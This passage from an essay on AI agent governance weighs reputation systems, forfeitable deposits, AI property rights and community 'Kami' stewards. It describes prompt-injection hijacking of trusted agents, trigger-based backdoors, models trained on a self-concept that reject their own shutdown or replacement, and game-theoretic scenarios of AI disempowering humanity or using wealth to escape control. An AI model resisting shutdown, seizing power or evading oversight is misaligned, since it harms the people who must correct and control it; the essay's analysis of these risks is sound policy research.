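8. Social learning: others see what happens to offenders and adjust their own conduct.

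Hu and colleagues argue that humans meet all eight because they have bodies, which persist, suffer and cannot be in two places at once. But even a body isn't always enough. People with dissociative identity disorder shift between identity states with gaps in memory, and courts have never settled whether to hold each state responsible or the body they share. Hu and colleagues see agents as a harder case of the same kind. But holding the shared body responsible has an obvious counterpart for agents, which is to hold the operator responsible for every configuration it runs.

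The loop as a whole may need all eight conditions, but a record can inform people even if its holder doesn't mind a bad one, as reviews of a fridge do. Hu and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that a manufactured product stays the same after people review it, and that its maker is liable for defects. That reply is fair, but it relies on the fridge's stability and its maker's liability, not on any capacity to suffer. So there are two arguments to test, one that an agent's record doesn't predict its conduct and the other that the threat of a bad record doesn't improve that conduct.

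### Four features of agents

An operator can replace parts of an agent's configuration while keeping its name. Hu and colleagues compare such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one until none of the originals was left. A single name may even cover several agents that pass work to one another.

A language-model agent's persona can also change. The same model can play a patient tutor or a ruthless negotiator, depending on its instructions. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona made a model's language up to six times as toxic. Other researchers have trained models to behave well until a trigger appears, so people can't use a model's record from before the trigger to foresee the change.

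A language-model agent's memory can be removed without changing the model. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while the agent works, so anything it remembers is either in the text it is currently processing or in a separate store that the operator can edit or wipe. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has served a prison sentence. The agent might write a convincing apology, but it would lose the lesson as soon as someone cleared the text.

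Finally, an operator can start an identical copy of an agent in seconds, so deleting an agent that has misbehaved achieves little if the same configuration returns under another name.

### Three ways to escape a record

Suppose a translation agent has earned 500 good ratings with an expensive model, and its operator then switches to one that costs a tenth as much and makes more mistakes. The agent keeps its name and ratings. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering, though it can happen without dishonesty, because model suppliers often update their models without notice. On the Ethereum registry, an operator could switch models without affecting the agent's number or ratings.

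An operator can also start afresh by renaming an agent that has lost a customer's money. This is the problem of cheap pseudonyms. The renamed agent keeps the skills and habits that made it useful.

The remaining method is to copy a trusted agent. For example, someone could send thousands of questions to a well-regarded tax adviser and train another model to imitate its answers. The copy sounds like the original, so customers may trust it, but the copier can make it favor a particular investment fund. This objection to reputation systems is weaker than the other two because only customers who judge the copy by its resemblance to the original would trust it. A customer who looked up its record would find none.

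### When a trusted agent is hijacked

Outsiders can sometimes take control of an agent through material it reads, such as a web page or an email, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from information. Hu and colleagues argue that a good reputation makes such an attack more harmful. People give a trusted agent more access and check its work less, and other agents act on its messages. Suppose a company lets an established bookkeeping agent pay bills of up to 10,000 euros without approval, but limits a new one to 100. An attacker who controls the established agent can steal a hundred times as much per payment.

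The bookkeeping agent's record may be accurate about its ordinary conduct, but it doesn't measure how easily someone else could take over the agent. Human developers have the same weakness. Attackers have used stolen credentials to release malicious code through trusted accounts. This is a good reason to limit what any one party can do unchecked, however good its record.

### Responding to a loss without suffering it

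The condition of sanction sensitivity combines suffering a loss when shunned with changing one's conduct to avoid exclusion. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents do neither. They may well be right that the agents suffer no loss, but it doesn't follow that the agents won't change their conduct. For example, a chess program protects its queen, though nobody thinks it suffers when the queen is captured.

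Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested directly whether language models cooperate more when told that future opponents will see their choices. Five small open models played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers. In half the trials, the instructions said that future opponents would see the model's choice, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when the choice was public, and ordinary instruction-following models 3.9 points more often. Because each game lasted only one round, the models were responding to a description of the future, not to punishment they had experienced. When choices were anonymous, the reasoning models in some cases cheated opponents with the best possible reputation more often than opponents with a slightly worse one.

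These results agree with those of the gossip experiments, in which agents gave more when others would hear about it. But models don't always respond as a designer would expect. In *CoopEval* (2026), reputation worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI experts selling services to buyers who couldn't judge whether they needed them, much as a driver can't tell whether a car needs a new clutch. Among experts that aimed for overall efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate work but increased unnecessary work. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts, because the AI customers didn't punish them.

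Agents can also be bad at punishing one another. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small models saw what each member of their group had contributed to a common pot and could then pay to sanction other members. They tended to punish those who had contributed more, and contributions fell. The cost of the sanction caused the fall, since it made no real difference whether the instructions called it a "fee" or a "punishment". The models therefore responded to a loss, but in a way that made the group worse off. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns more generally that a penalty designed for a perfectly rational seller may not affect a model whose choices depend on the wording of its instructions.

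Hu and colleagues make a better point about how long any response lasts, since a lesson that exists only in the text an agent is processing will disappear with that text. But the agent doesn't need to remember its reputation if it receives the current record before each job. This solution depends on the operator, who decides what the agent reads and can remove the incentive by leaving out the record or telling the agent that its account will close tomorrow.

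### What the stability studies measured

Hu and colleagues' main evidence that agents cannot keep a stable identity is a score of zero in Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*. Perrier and Bennett gave GPT-4o mini a name, a role and a set of attributes, then put it through conversations and disruptions. They scored five aspects of its identity in each of five experiments. Every score was either 0 or 1:

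| Aspect | What the agent had to do | Experiments with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | State its assigned name and role | 0 of 5 |
| Continuity | Recall information from earlier in the session | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | Give matching answers to reworded questions | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | Describe itself the same way in a later session | 3 of 5 |
| Recovery | Return to its identity after a disruption | 1 of 5 |

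The zeros come from a strict test that counts a self-description only if it is close enough to the expected one. Perrier and Bennett write that the result "does not mean a total lack of identity", and suggest that a looser test could replace it. They also found that an agent could fail this test and still plan well. A customer who needs a contract translated cares about the accuracy of the translation rather than the agent's ability to describe itself.

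The persistence scores are also cruder than they look. The formula divides the difference between successive self-descriptions by the largest difference between any two. The persistence experiment had only two sessions, so these are the same number. Any appreciable change gives a score near 0, and only practically identical descriptions give 1.

Perrier and Bennett's earlier paper, *Position* (2025), argues that language-model agents face an "identity crisis", and Hu and colleagues conclude from it that the instability is inherent to agents. But *Position* recommends measuring and reducing the agents' faults, which makes sense only if some agents are more stable than others, and it doesn't oppose using them. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) offers a more demanding test, which also checks whether deployed agents act on an assigned identity, protect it and update it when they should. It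 found that agents left out some parts of their identity but not others.

Persona drift may matter more to customers, since it affects what an agent does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of three open models in their normal assistant role with their activity in 275 other roles. They used this comparison to measure how close the models stayed to their normal role in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to it when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

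The content of a user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where a model's next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Drift was therefore more a reaction to the topic than a steady decay. It could still do harm, because models that had moved further from the assistant role were more likely to answer dangerous requests. When Lu and colleagues kept the models' internal activity within its normal range, harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of ability on standard tests.

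These findings support a narrower conclusion than Hu and colleagues draw. An agent's record as a programmer may be a good guide to its next program but a poor one to how it will talk to someone in distress. That is a reason to keep separate records for different kinds of work, as *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes.

### Where a model draws the boundary of itself

Whether exclusion counts as a loss to an agent may depend on what the agent takes itself to be. Hu and colleagues cite experiments from *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026). In these, changing the boundary of what a model took to be itself altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did, and the interviewer's expectations influenced how models described themselves. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists the six possibilities that Douglas and colleagues consider: the weights, the running instance, a collective,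 a lineage of models, a character, and the whole system in its surroundings. It adds that a model's willingness to adopt one of these boundaries doesn't show that the boundary is real.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to identify with different things. The training examples specified what "I" referred to and when it would cease to exist, but included no wishes or values. Hao and Ho then asked each model about an identical copy running elsewhere, and whether it would approve a plan to shut it down and give its work to a replacement.

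| Trained to identify with | Called the copy "me" | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

If these answers predict how the models would act, shutting down one process would be a serious sanction for a model that identifies with that process, but a mild one for a model that identifies with weights that also run elsewhere. To deter the second model, the community would have to exclude every copy. But the answers are only choices in hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version once.

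The study supports Hu and colleagues' claim that an agent's sense of self is easy to change. It also suggests that developers could choose a sense of self that makes exclusion matter to the agent. But models became more likely to reject a plan to end whatever they identified with, by 45 percentage points when that was their weights and 52 when it was the running process. An agent with a strong interest in keeping its place in a community might also resist people who had good reason to remove it.

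### The people behind the agent

Many of the conditions that fail for an agent hold for its operator, as long as others can find out who that is:

| Condition | The agent by itself | An identifiable operator |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Only while the operator keeps the name | Yes, for a registered person or company |
| Behavioural continuity | Within one configuration, on similar tasks | Partly, since habits of testing and care may last |
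| Iteration | Often no, if it does one job and stops | Yes, while it stays in business |
| Memory | Only if someone stores and supplies it | Yes |
| Observability | Good, if someone logs its actions | Weaker, since its instructions are usually private |
| Sanction sensitivity | Uneven, and only while it has the record | Yes, if it values the business or its good name |
| Costly identity | No | Usually, though shell companies are cheap |
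| Social learning | Only through shared records or new training | Yes |

A developer such as OpenAI meets most of these conditions too. It has a well-known name and many customers to lose, and it receives complaints about a faulty model from all of them. But it controls only the model, not the instructions and tools that each operator adds.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works today for commercial services with a known owner. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top may take the blame for conduct they neither understood nor controlled. In the extreme case, nobody is left to blame, for instance when an agent keeps running after its owner has abandoned it, or when an agent was created by other agents. They cite agents on a blockchain that already control their own digital wallets.

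Delegation weakens the operator's incentive by making offences harder to trace. Suppose the community notices half of all offences, and investigators can trace each hand-off to the previous party nine times out of ten. After five hand-offs, the chance that an offence has any consequences for the operator is 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 30 per cent. That figure, rather than 50 per cent, is the q in the operator's condition for helping.

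Better tracing would make it harder to escape a bad reputation by switching to new agents. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that creates several others to make fraudulent phone calls. If each caller has an identifier that links back to the original agent, the telephone company and the police can follow the links to its user. Services could also refuse agents without an identifier, or limit what they can do. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a system in which new agents inherit the collective reputation of their creators, so creators cannot shed a bad reputation by making more agents. It leaves open whether a sanctioned operator should be allowed to create new agents at all.

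### How well the replies work

One objection to Hu and colleagues is that corporations have reputations but no bodies. They reply that there are people behind a corporation: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. This explains why it is hard to deter a shell company with nobody behind it. But with this reply they also concede that something without a body can hold a reputation if it is controlled by people with enough to lose, as many agents are. One proposal for ensuring that agents have such people behind them is companies run by AI but owned by people.

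The reply that operators' responsibility fades as chains of delegation grow is convincing for agents whose owners are unknown. The attack on Scott Shambaugh shows that the link between an agent and its operator can be weak even when there is only one of each, but it doesn't show that the link has to be weak. A community can require a strong link as a condition of entry.

Continual learning, in which a model's weights change with experience, might give criticism a lasting effect. Hu and colleagues reply that it would also make an agent's conduct less stable, so old ratings would predict that conduct less well. They are right about the ratings, but people who respond to criticism also change, and their communities want them to. Learning would undermine a reputation mainly if the agent changed in ways unrelated to the criticism.

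People change too, but nobody can copy a person, run a thousand copies at once or reset one to an earlier state. This is a strong argument against applying human reputation systems to agents unaltered. Hu and colleagues add that people feel the consequences of what they do, but that matters to deterrence only if an agent cannot respond to consequences without feeling them. They also cite Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) for the idea that human continuity is a "further fact" that agents lack. But Parfit argued that there is no such further fact and that survival consists in physical and psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. On that view, the useful question is how much continuity a particular agent has.

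### Tying a record to a configuration

Hu and colleagues themselves suggest "configuration binding" to stop operators from swapping configurations. For example, software could compute a short code from an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory. Changing a single character would change the code, and the new configuration would have to earn a new record. Cryptographic proofs could show customers that an agent matched its registered configuration without revealing trade secrets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the "granularity problem" of deciding how large a change must be before the record lapses.

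If every change to an agent resets its record, an agent that takes notes on each job would never have more than one rating, because its memory changes after every job. Even if notes don't count as changes, an agent that does 20 jobs a day and gets a small adjustment every three days would complete only 60 jobs before each reset, fewer than the 100 or so transactions that an informative record on eBay seems to need. Operators would also have a reason to delay security fixes, since each fix would reset the record. Worse, an operator could clear an agent's bad record with an edit as small as moving a comma.

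If changes don't affect the record, the translation agent keeps its 500 good ratings while a cheaper model does the work. A compromise would be to keep old ratings but give them less weight. Suppose an agent with 196 good ratings out of 200 changes its model, and half of its next 20 jobs go wrong.

| Treatment of the old ratings | Score after 20 more jobs |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 50% |
| Count each as a fifth of a new one | 82% |
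| Count them in full | 94% |

The right weight depends on how much the change affects the agent's behavior, which is hard to know in advance. A new model may behave much like the old one, while one extra sentence in the instructions can make an honest seller dishonest.

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that would leave more of this judgement to the customer. Each identifier has one part for the AI system and another for the instance, which is roughly a single conversation. The system's part changes when the underlying model does, so a version with further training gets a new identifier, which links to the original's. A conversation that a user reopens keeps its old identifier. The identifier can also list past incidents involving that instance, that user, that version or all versions. A customer can therefore see that a version is new and still check how earlier versions behaved.

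Hu and colleagues object that such identifiers name only the container and not the configuration inside it. They argue that aircraft tail numbers work better because engineers can inspect an aircraft and must recertify it after modifications, whereas an operator can change an agent without telling anyone. This is only partly fair to Chan and colleagues, whose identifiers can include the agent's instructions and memory and do change with the model. The main weakness is verification, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, proving who issued an identifier doesn't prove that its contents are accurate. They give the example of OpenAI, which by April 2024 had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes the system. Users could also break the link to an old conversation by copying its contents into a new one, and people who run agents on their own computers have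 no company to issue an identifier.

*The Agent Economy* suggests that agents could prove which model they run with a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model. This would expose the translation agent's cheaper model, but not a change to its instructions or memory.

If customers had reliable proof of an agent's whole configuration, the ease of copying agents would become an advantage. Customers learn very little about each of a thousand human translators who do one job each, whereas a thousand jobs done by identical copies of an agent give them a thousand observations of the same configuration. A serious fault in one copy is then a warning about all the others. But the proof would have to cover everything that affects the agent's conduct, including what it has just read. A hijacked agent may have the same model, instructions and tools as the day before, and differ only in the email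 it has opened.

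## Deposits, property and legal liability for agents

A customer who can't tell whether an agent still has the configuration that earned its track record can instead ask for a deposit, which is worth the same whichever model runs the agent. Some legal scholars propose that AI systems should own property or run companies, so that courts would have assets to seize. The community here is everyone who deals with such an agent and anyone its conduct might harm.

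### How a forfeitable deposit works

Suppose a shop hires an agent to handle its payments for a month. Before the agent starts, its operator pays a deposit to a third party, such as a bank or a program on a blockchain, so that neither side can take the money alone. The contract defines misconduct, such as sending money to an account that isn't on the shop's list, and names a judge. If nobody complains in time, the third party returns the deposit. If the shop complains and the judge agrees, the third party uses the deposit to pay the shop for its loss and distributes the rest as the contract specifies.

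Ethereum already requires such deposits, though from the people who maintain its ledger rather than from AI agents. Operators who help confirm new entries lock up at least 32 ether, the blockchain's currency, and lose part of it if their software signs two contradictory versions of the record. This has happened hundreds of times. The two signatures prove the offence, so no judge is needed, but an operator who runs the same software on two machines by mistake also loses money. A program can't decide so easily whether a translation was careless. Independent checks like those planned for ERC-8004's validation registry could provide evidence, but someone would still have to rule on it.

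### How large the deposit has to be

Let G be the gain from cheating, q the chance of being caught and convicted, S the value of the standing that a conviction would destroy, and D the deposit. Cheating doesn't pay if

G ≤ q(S + D)

so the deposit must be at least G/q − S. If an agent could gain $10,000, the chance of conviction is one half and its standing is worth $3,000, the deposit must be 20,000 − 3,000 = $17,000.

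| Chance of conviction | No standing | Standing worth $3,000 | Standing worth $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $11,111 | $8,111 | none needed |
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $97,000 | $85,000 |

These figures assume that a convicted cheat keeps the $10,000. If the judge can also recover it, a cheat profits only when undetected. The condition then becomes (1 − q)G ≤ q(S + D), and $7,000 is enough in the example.

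Newcomers have to deposit the most, much as they pay dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, but an honest newcomer gets the deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. At 10 per cent interest, a $17,000 deposit costs $1,700 a year, which is more than a quarter of the income of an agent that earns $500 a month. A large firm can borrow more cheaply and may hardly notice the cost. It may also want to use one deposit for all its agents, but then 100 copies could each cheat for $10,000 on the same day, gaining $1 million and forfeiting the deposit only once. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of jobs in progress.

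An insurer could provide a small operator's deposit in return for a premium. The operator then has less to lose from cheating, unless the insurer can demand the money back, raise the premium or refuse further cover. A careful insurer would check the operator's record before setting the premium, so an operator with a good reputation would pay less.

A relational stake is harder to escape because nobody can insure or sell it in this way, and an operator can't withdraw it just before cheating. An operator can withdraw a deposit as soon as the contract allows, so whoever holds the money has to keep it until customers have had time to discover a fault, which could take years for a hidden software flaw. Money has the advantage that both sides know what it is worth, whereas a customer can only guess how much an operator values its standing.

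### Judges who gain from a conviction

Judges also convict honest agents. If this happens with probability f, honesty no longer protects the deposit completely, and the condition becomes

G ≤ (q − f)(S + D)

With f = 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the deposit rises from $17,000 to $22,000. An honest operator loses an average of $2,500 per contract, which it must recover through higher prices. If the judge convicts honest and dishonest agents equally often, no deposit is large enough.

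A larger deposit also makes corruption more profitable. A guilty operator with $20,000 at stake would pay a judge almost that much for an acquittal. A judge who keeps part of every forfeited deposit has a reason to convict innocent operators. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all its victims' assets and used them to find more victims. It targeted wealthy merchants, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they couldn't collect debts from people in its prisons.

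Customers have a similar temptation if they receive the whole deposit, since a false complaint about a $500 job could bring them $17,000. A contract can reduce this temptation by paying customers only for losses they can prove and destroying the rest, so that the operator still loses the full deposit but nobody else profits from it.

### Harms larger than the deposit

The required deposit depends on what the agent gains by misbehaving, which may be far less than the harm to others. Suppose a safety check costs $10,000, and skipping it creates a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost other people $10 million. The check prevents an average loss of $100,000, so it is well worth doing. But an operator with $20,000 of money and standing at stake saves $10,000 by skipping it and loses only $200 on average. To change that decision, the deposit would have to be 10,000/0.01 − 3,000 = $997,000.

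A party that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance helps when an insurer can afford the loss and check the operator's precautions. Requiring permission in advance is safer for the largest harms, since a disaster may leave no insurer able to pay and no court able to order payment.

### Property as a reason to keep the peace

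Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, consider AI systems that could do harm on that scale. These systems have goals that conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and are roughly as capable as humans. Today the law treats any AI as its developer's property, so the developer can legally switch it off or retrain it, and will want to if its goals are wrong. Threatening such a system with a fine would not deter it, because it owns nothing and already expects to be switched off or retrained.

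Their model treats humanity and AI as two players. An "attack" by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, while an attack by the AI means permanently disempowering people.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

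A right not to be deleted is a fragile remedy. It works in one version of the model, where people give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they would get by exploiting an obedient AI. The AI then prefers obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000), and people prefer exploiting it (3,500) to leaving it alone (3,000). But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Such a right is also hard to believe in, since people lose something with every concession and could later change their minds.

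Salib and Goldstein therefore propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which would benefit both sides. A person might give an AI computing power in return for a vaccine design, and a court could enforce the bargain. No court could enforce a promise not to attack humanity, because no court would remain after a successful attack. Trade can protect the peace indirectly, since an attack would end the trade. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

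This calculation counts a trade in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if a party is impatient enough, no number of trades is enough. If it values each trade at γ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth 3,000. Fast trade makes this condition easier to meet. With 1,000 trades a day, a party that valued tomorrow's trades at only 55 per cent of today's would just meet it.

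Fear of being attacked can also prevent peace. Suppose the AI thinks people will attack with probability p, and that lasting peace is worth V to it. Trading is worth (1 − p)V on average, while attacking is worth 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p). If V is 5,001, a 0.1 per cent chance of a human attack makes attacking the better choice. If V is 14,000, attacking is better only when that chance exceeds 90 per cent. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains possible even if the AI has rights. They recommend granting the rights early, while people could still dominate the AI, because giving up that advantage would be a credible sign of peaceful intentions.

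The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities, which found less religious conflict today where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results make the mechanism plausible, but the people studied couldn't copy themselves, and neither community could do entirely without the other's labour.

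### Companies that AIs run and people own

An AI can already control property through a company. According to LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2021), Shawn Bayern showed in 2014 that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in charge of a limited liability company. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents.

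*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a special form of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that can own property, make contracts and go to court. Its human owners must register publicly, so that victims can trace an agent's actions to a person even after many hand-offs between agents. Like shareholders, the owners normally risk only what they have invested, but a court can hold them personally liable if, for example, they gave the company too little money or used it to hide a fraud.

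The AI that manages the company holds a secret digital key and can give other agents tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. It can revoke these tokens later. Banks and customers check the token before they deal with an agent. Anything an agent does with a valid token counts as the company's act, so the company can't escape liability by blaming the agent.

Arbel and colleagues also want fines to influence the AIs themselves, because owners can't watch everything their agents do. A fine works only if it falls on a unit with reasonably stable goals, and a changing group of models and copies may not be one. They expect A-corps to become such units without anyone having to work out where one AI ends and another begins. An AI needs computing power and money to pursue any goal, and in an A-corp the company owns both. The manager therefore has reason to share control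 only with agents that have the same goal.

For example, one copy of a model has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not spend money. Some managers will misjudge whom to trust. Their companies will waste money on conflicting projects until they can't pay for computing power, while better-organised companies will survive.

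This partly answers Hu and colleagues' objection that an agent's parts can change while its name stays the same. A company can keep its debts and assets while every model in it changes. But the selection Arbel and colleagues describe favours companies with consistent goals, and such companies need not be honest. A well-organised fraud that the authorities catch once in a hundred times could survive for years. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that LoPucki feared companies run by algorithms would mostly serve criminals, and that he wanted to ban such companies.

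A company also has to own enough to make a fine effective. An A-corp with $1,000 can lose only $1,000 plus its standing, and it may pay out its profits before a victim reaches court. Courts can pursue the owners, which helps, but a deposit held by a third party would be more certain because the company couldn't spend it first.

Salib and Goldstein argue that contracts give an AI little incentive if someone else can take the proceeds. So an A-corp's AI managers have much less reason to protect its assets if the owners can take them all whenever they like. But removing that power would give the owners less control over an AI that turns out to have bad goals.

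Another criticism of *How to Count AIs* is that it treats AI agents as more stable than they are. *The Static Agent Assumption* accepts that the law needs a way to reach beyond the humans behind an agent, but argues that the A-corp wrongly assumes persistent agents whose intentions stay at a fixed level. The manager can revoke subordinate agents' tokens, so the tokens are a reasonable safeguard against changes in those agents. They offer no protection if the manager itself changes, because it holds the key.

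### Whether an agent would mind losing its property

Hu and colleagues doubt that a language-model agent experiences any sanction as a loss. Arbel and colleagues think a fine can influence an agent without being experienced that way, because it leaves less money for the computing power the agent needs, and a competent agent will take that into account when it plans.

But a fine hinders an agent only if it takes something the agent still needs. If a company has $20,000 and its AI needs $1,000 to finish its task, a $19,000 fine doesn't affect the task. An agent that can complete its goal with one harmful act has no use for the money afterwards, so a later fine wouldn't deter it. The argument for fines is therefore much stronger for an agent with a long or unlimited project than for one that books a single flight.

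Even if the agent is indifferent, its owners lose their investment and may choose a better model or supervise it more closely in response. This helps less with the systems that most worry Salib and Goldstein, which may act against their owners' wishes and beyond their control.

### Wealth that adds power

Property gives an AI something to lose, but the AI could also use it to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that people can control a weak AI even if it has some money, and that an overwhelmingly strong one doesn't need rights to do as it likes. For AIs between these extremes, their model predicts conflict if the AIs have no rights, so granting rights can at worst delay it. They admit that the delay could be disastrous if an AI used its wealth in the meantime to become too strong to resist.

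Salib and Goldstein's answer depends heavily on the assumption that conflict is otherwise almost certain. They acknowledge that other models are possible, including ones in which attacking isn't always the best choice. If an AI would have kept the peace anyway, giving it property increases its power without preventing a war.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights. An AI would need human oversight before it improved its own abilities, and it couldn't invest in weapons or political influence. It would have to disclose how it used its computing power. Violations could cost it money or bar it from certain kinds of business, as a dishonest lawyer loses the right to practise. Because a violation might not have caused harm yet, the penalty would depend on how much it helped the AI escape control. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely or a broad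 right to privacy. Enforcing these rules still depends on detecting violations, which becomes harder as AIs get better at concealing what they do.

Another way to limit what wealth can buy is to separate the agents' economy from the human one. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in groups of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. They propose fully or partly closed markets for such agents, with audits, human oversight and a system for managing reputations.

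In a fully closed market, an agent's earnings would be worthless outside it, so the agent couldn't use them to buy weapons. Money would become more like a relational stake, because an agent that lost its place in the market would also lose the use of its savings. But agents in such a market couldn't book flights or pay suppliers, and any opening that let them do useful work in the human economy would also give them a way to acquire power in it.

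### Agents that outgrow their stake

As an agent gains power, every term in the condition G ≤ q(S + D) can change in a way that makes the condition harder to meet. A stronger agent can take more, so G rises. It may be better at avoiding detection or resisting arrest, which would lower q. If it can do without its partners, its standing S is worth less to it. It may also be able to seize back its deposit D.

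Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could far surpass people and still benefit from trading with them, though they accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers. It maintains computers better than any technician, but maintenance takes computing time it could spend on finding primes. It may therefore pay people to do the maintenance, even though they are worse at it. This is comparative advantage, the same reason a busy lawyer might hire an accountant who is slower at tax returns than the lawyer is.

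The example works if the AI is short of computer chips, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy instead, people compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that it would do better to take the energy and let people starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that human work will pay enough to live on. If robots and chips become cheap, the AI may pay a technician less for a day's work than a day's food costs.

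War destroys resources, which gives a strong AI another reason to keep the peace. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 95 per cent, it could expect 76 per cent from a war and people only 4. Leaving aside the gains from trade, people who still owned most of the world would have to hand over about three quarters of it before the AI would do better from peace.

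Salib and Goldstein suggest making war more damaging for the AI, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack on humanity. If a war would destroy half of all resources instead of a fifth, an AI with a 95 per cent chance of winning could expect to end up with 47.5 per cent of the original resources. The threat works only if the AI can't disable the system first.

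## AI stewards bound to one community

An agent that owns property has a reason to resist people who want to take it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, propose agents that have a place in a community but no interest in keeping it. They call the project Civic AI and each agent a Kami, after the Shinto spirits that watch over a single river or grove. Each Kami serves one community, such as a school, a trade union or a neighbourhood.

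### A role that is meant to end

A Kami has one task and several built-in limits. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang's notes for a talk at Google DeepMind, lists a cap on resources, a date on which the agent stops, an agreement not to expand, and a requirement for a new democratic mandate for any change of task. Tang expects that without these limits there would be "imperial creep", in which an agent gradually takes on more than people asked of it. Elsewhere Tang describes a Kami as software that runs on an ordinary laptop and keeps its memory there, so its users can replace the language model without losing that memory.

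The project's website gives the example of a chatbot that a city launches after a flood to help people apply for emergency cash. The bot keeps each message in the original language beside a translation, and shows people how it used their words so that they can object. Under the proposal, residents could inspect, correct and switch off the bot, and it would also shut down once nobody needed it.

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* describes an agent that accepts "self-effacement to prioritize relational health over survival". If an agent doesn't mind losing its place, W in the condition c ≤ γqW is zero, and the ordinary deterrent of exclusion gives it no reason to behave well. Its good conduct has to come from its training and its limits, from an operator who wants to keep the contract, or from communities that replace bad stewards with better ones.

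In return, the agent has less reason to deceive or resist the people who want to remove it. Hao and Ho's models posed that danger, since they mostly rejected their own replacement after learning to identify with a running process. But an agent can still want to survive for the sake of its role, for example if it cares about the river it looks after and expects a worse successor. Developers would therefore have to train acceptance of shutdown separately from care for the community.

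### How a community would measure its steward

The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* defines relational health as the maintenance and flourishing of relationships among people and between people and AI. The project's website, Civic AI, divides this into six headline measures, based on the political theorist Joan Tronto's work on care:

| Principle | Headline measure | Question |
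|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Representation gap | Which affected groups are missing from the record? |
| Responsibility | Promise fidelity | What share of important promises has a named owner and is kept? |
| Competence | Verified execution rate | What share of audited decisions stayed within the limits and left a usable trace? |
| Responsiveness | Trust-under-loss | After a harm and an attempt at repair, do those affected trust the system more? |
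| Solidarity | Bridge index | Do different groups take part in shared decisions and endorse them? |
| Symbiosis | Exit readiness | Could the system hand over or stop on schedule without harming anyone's rights? |

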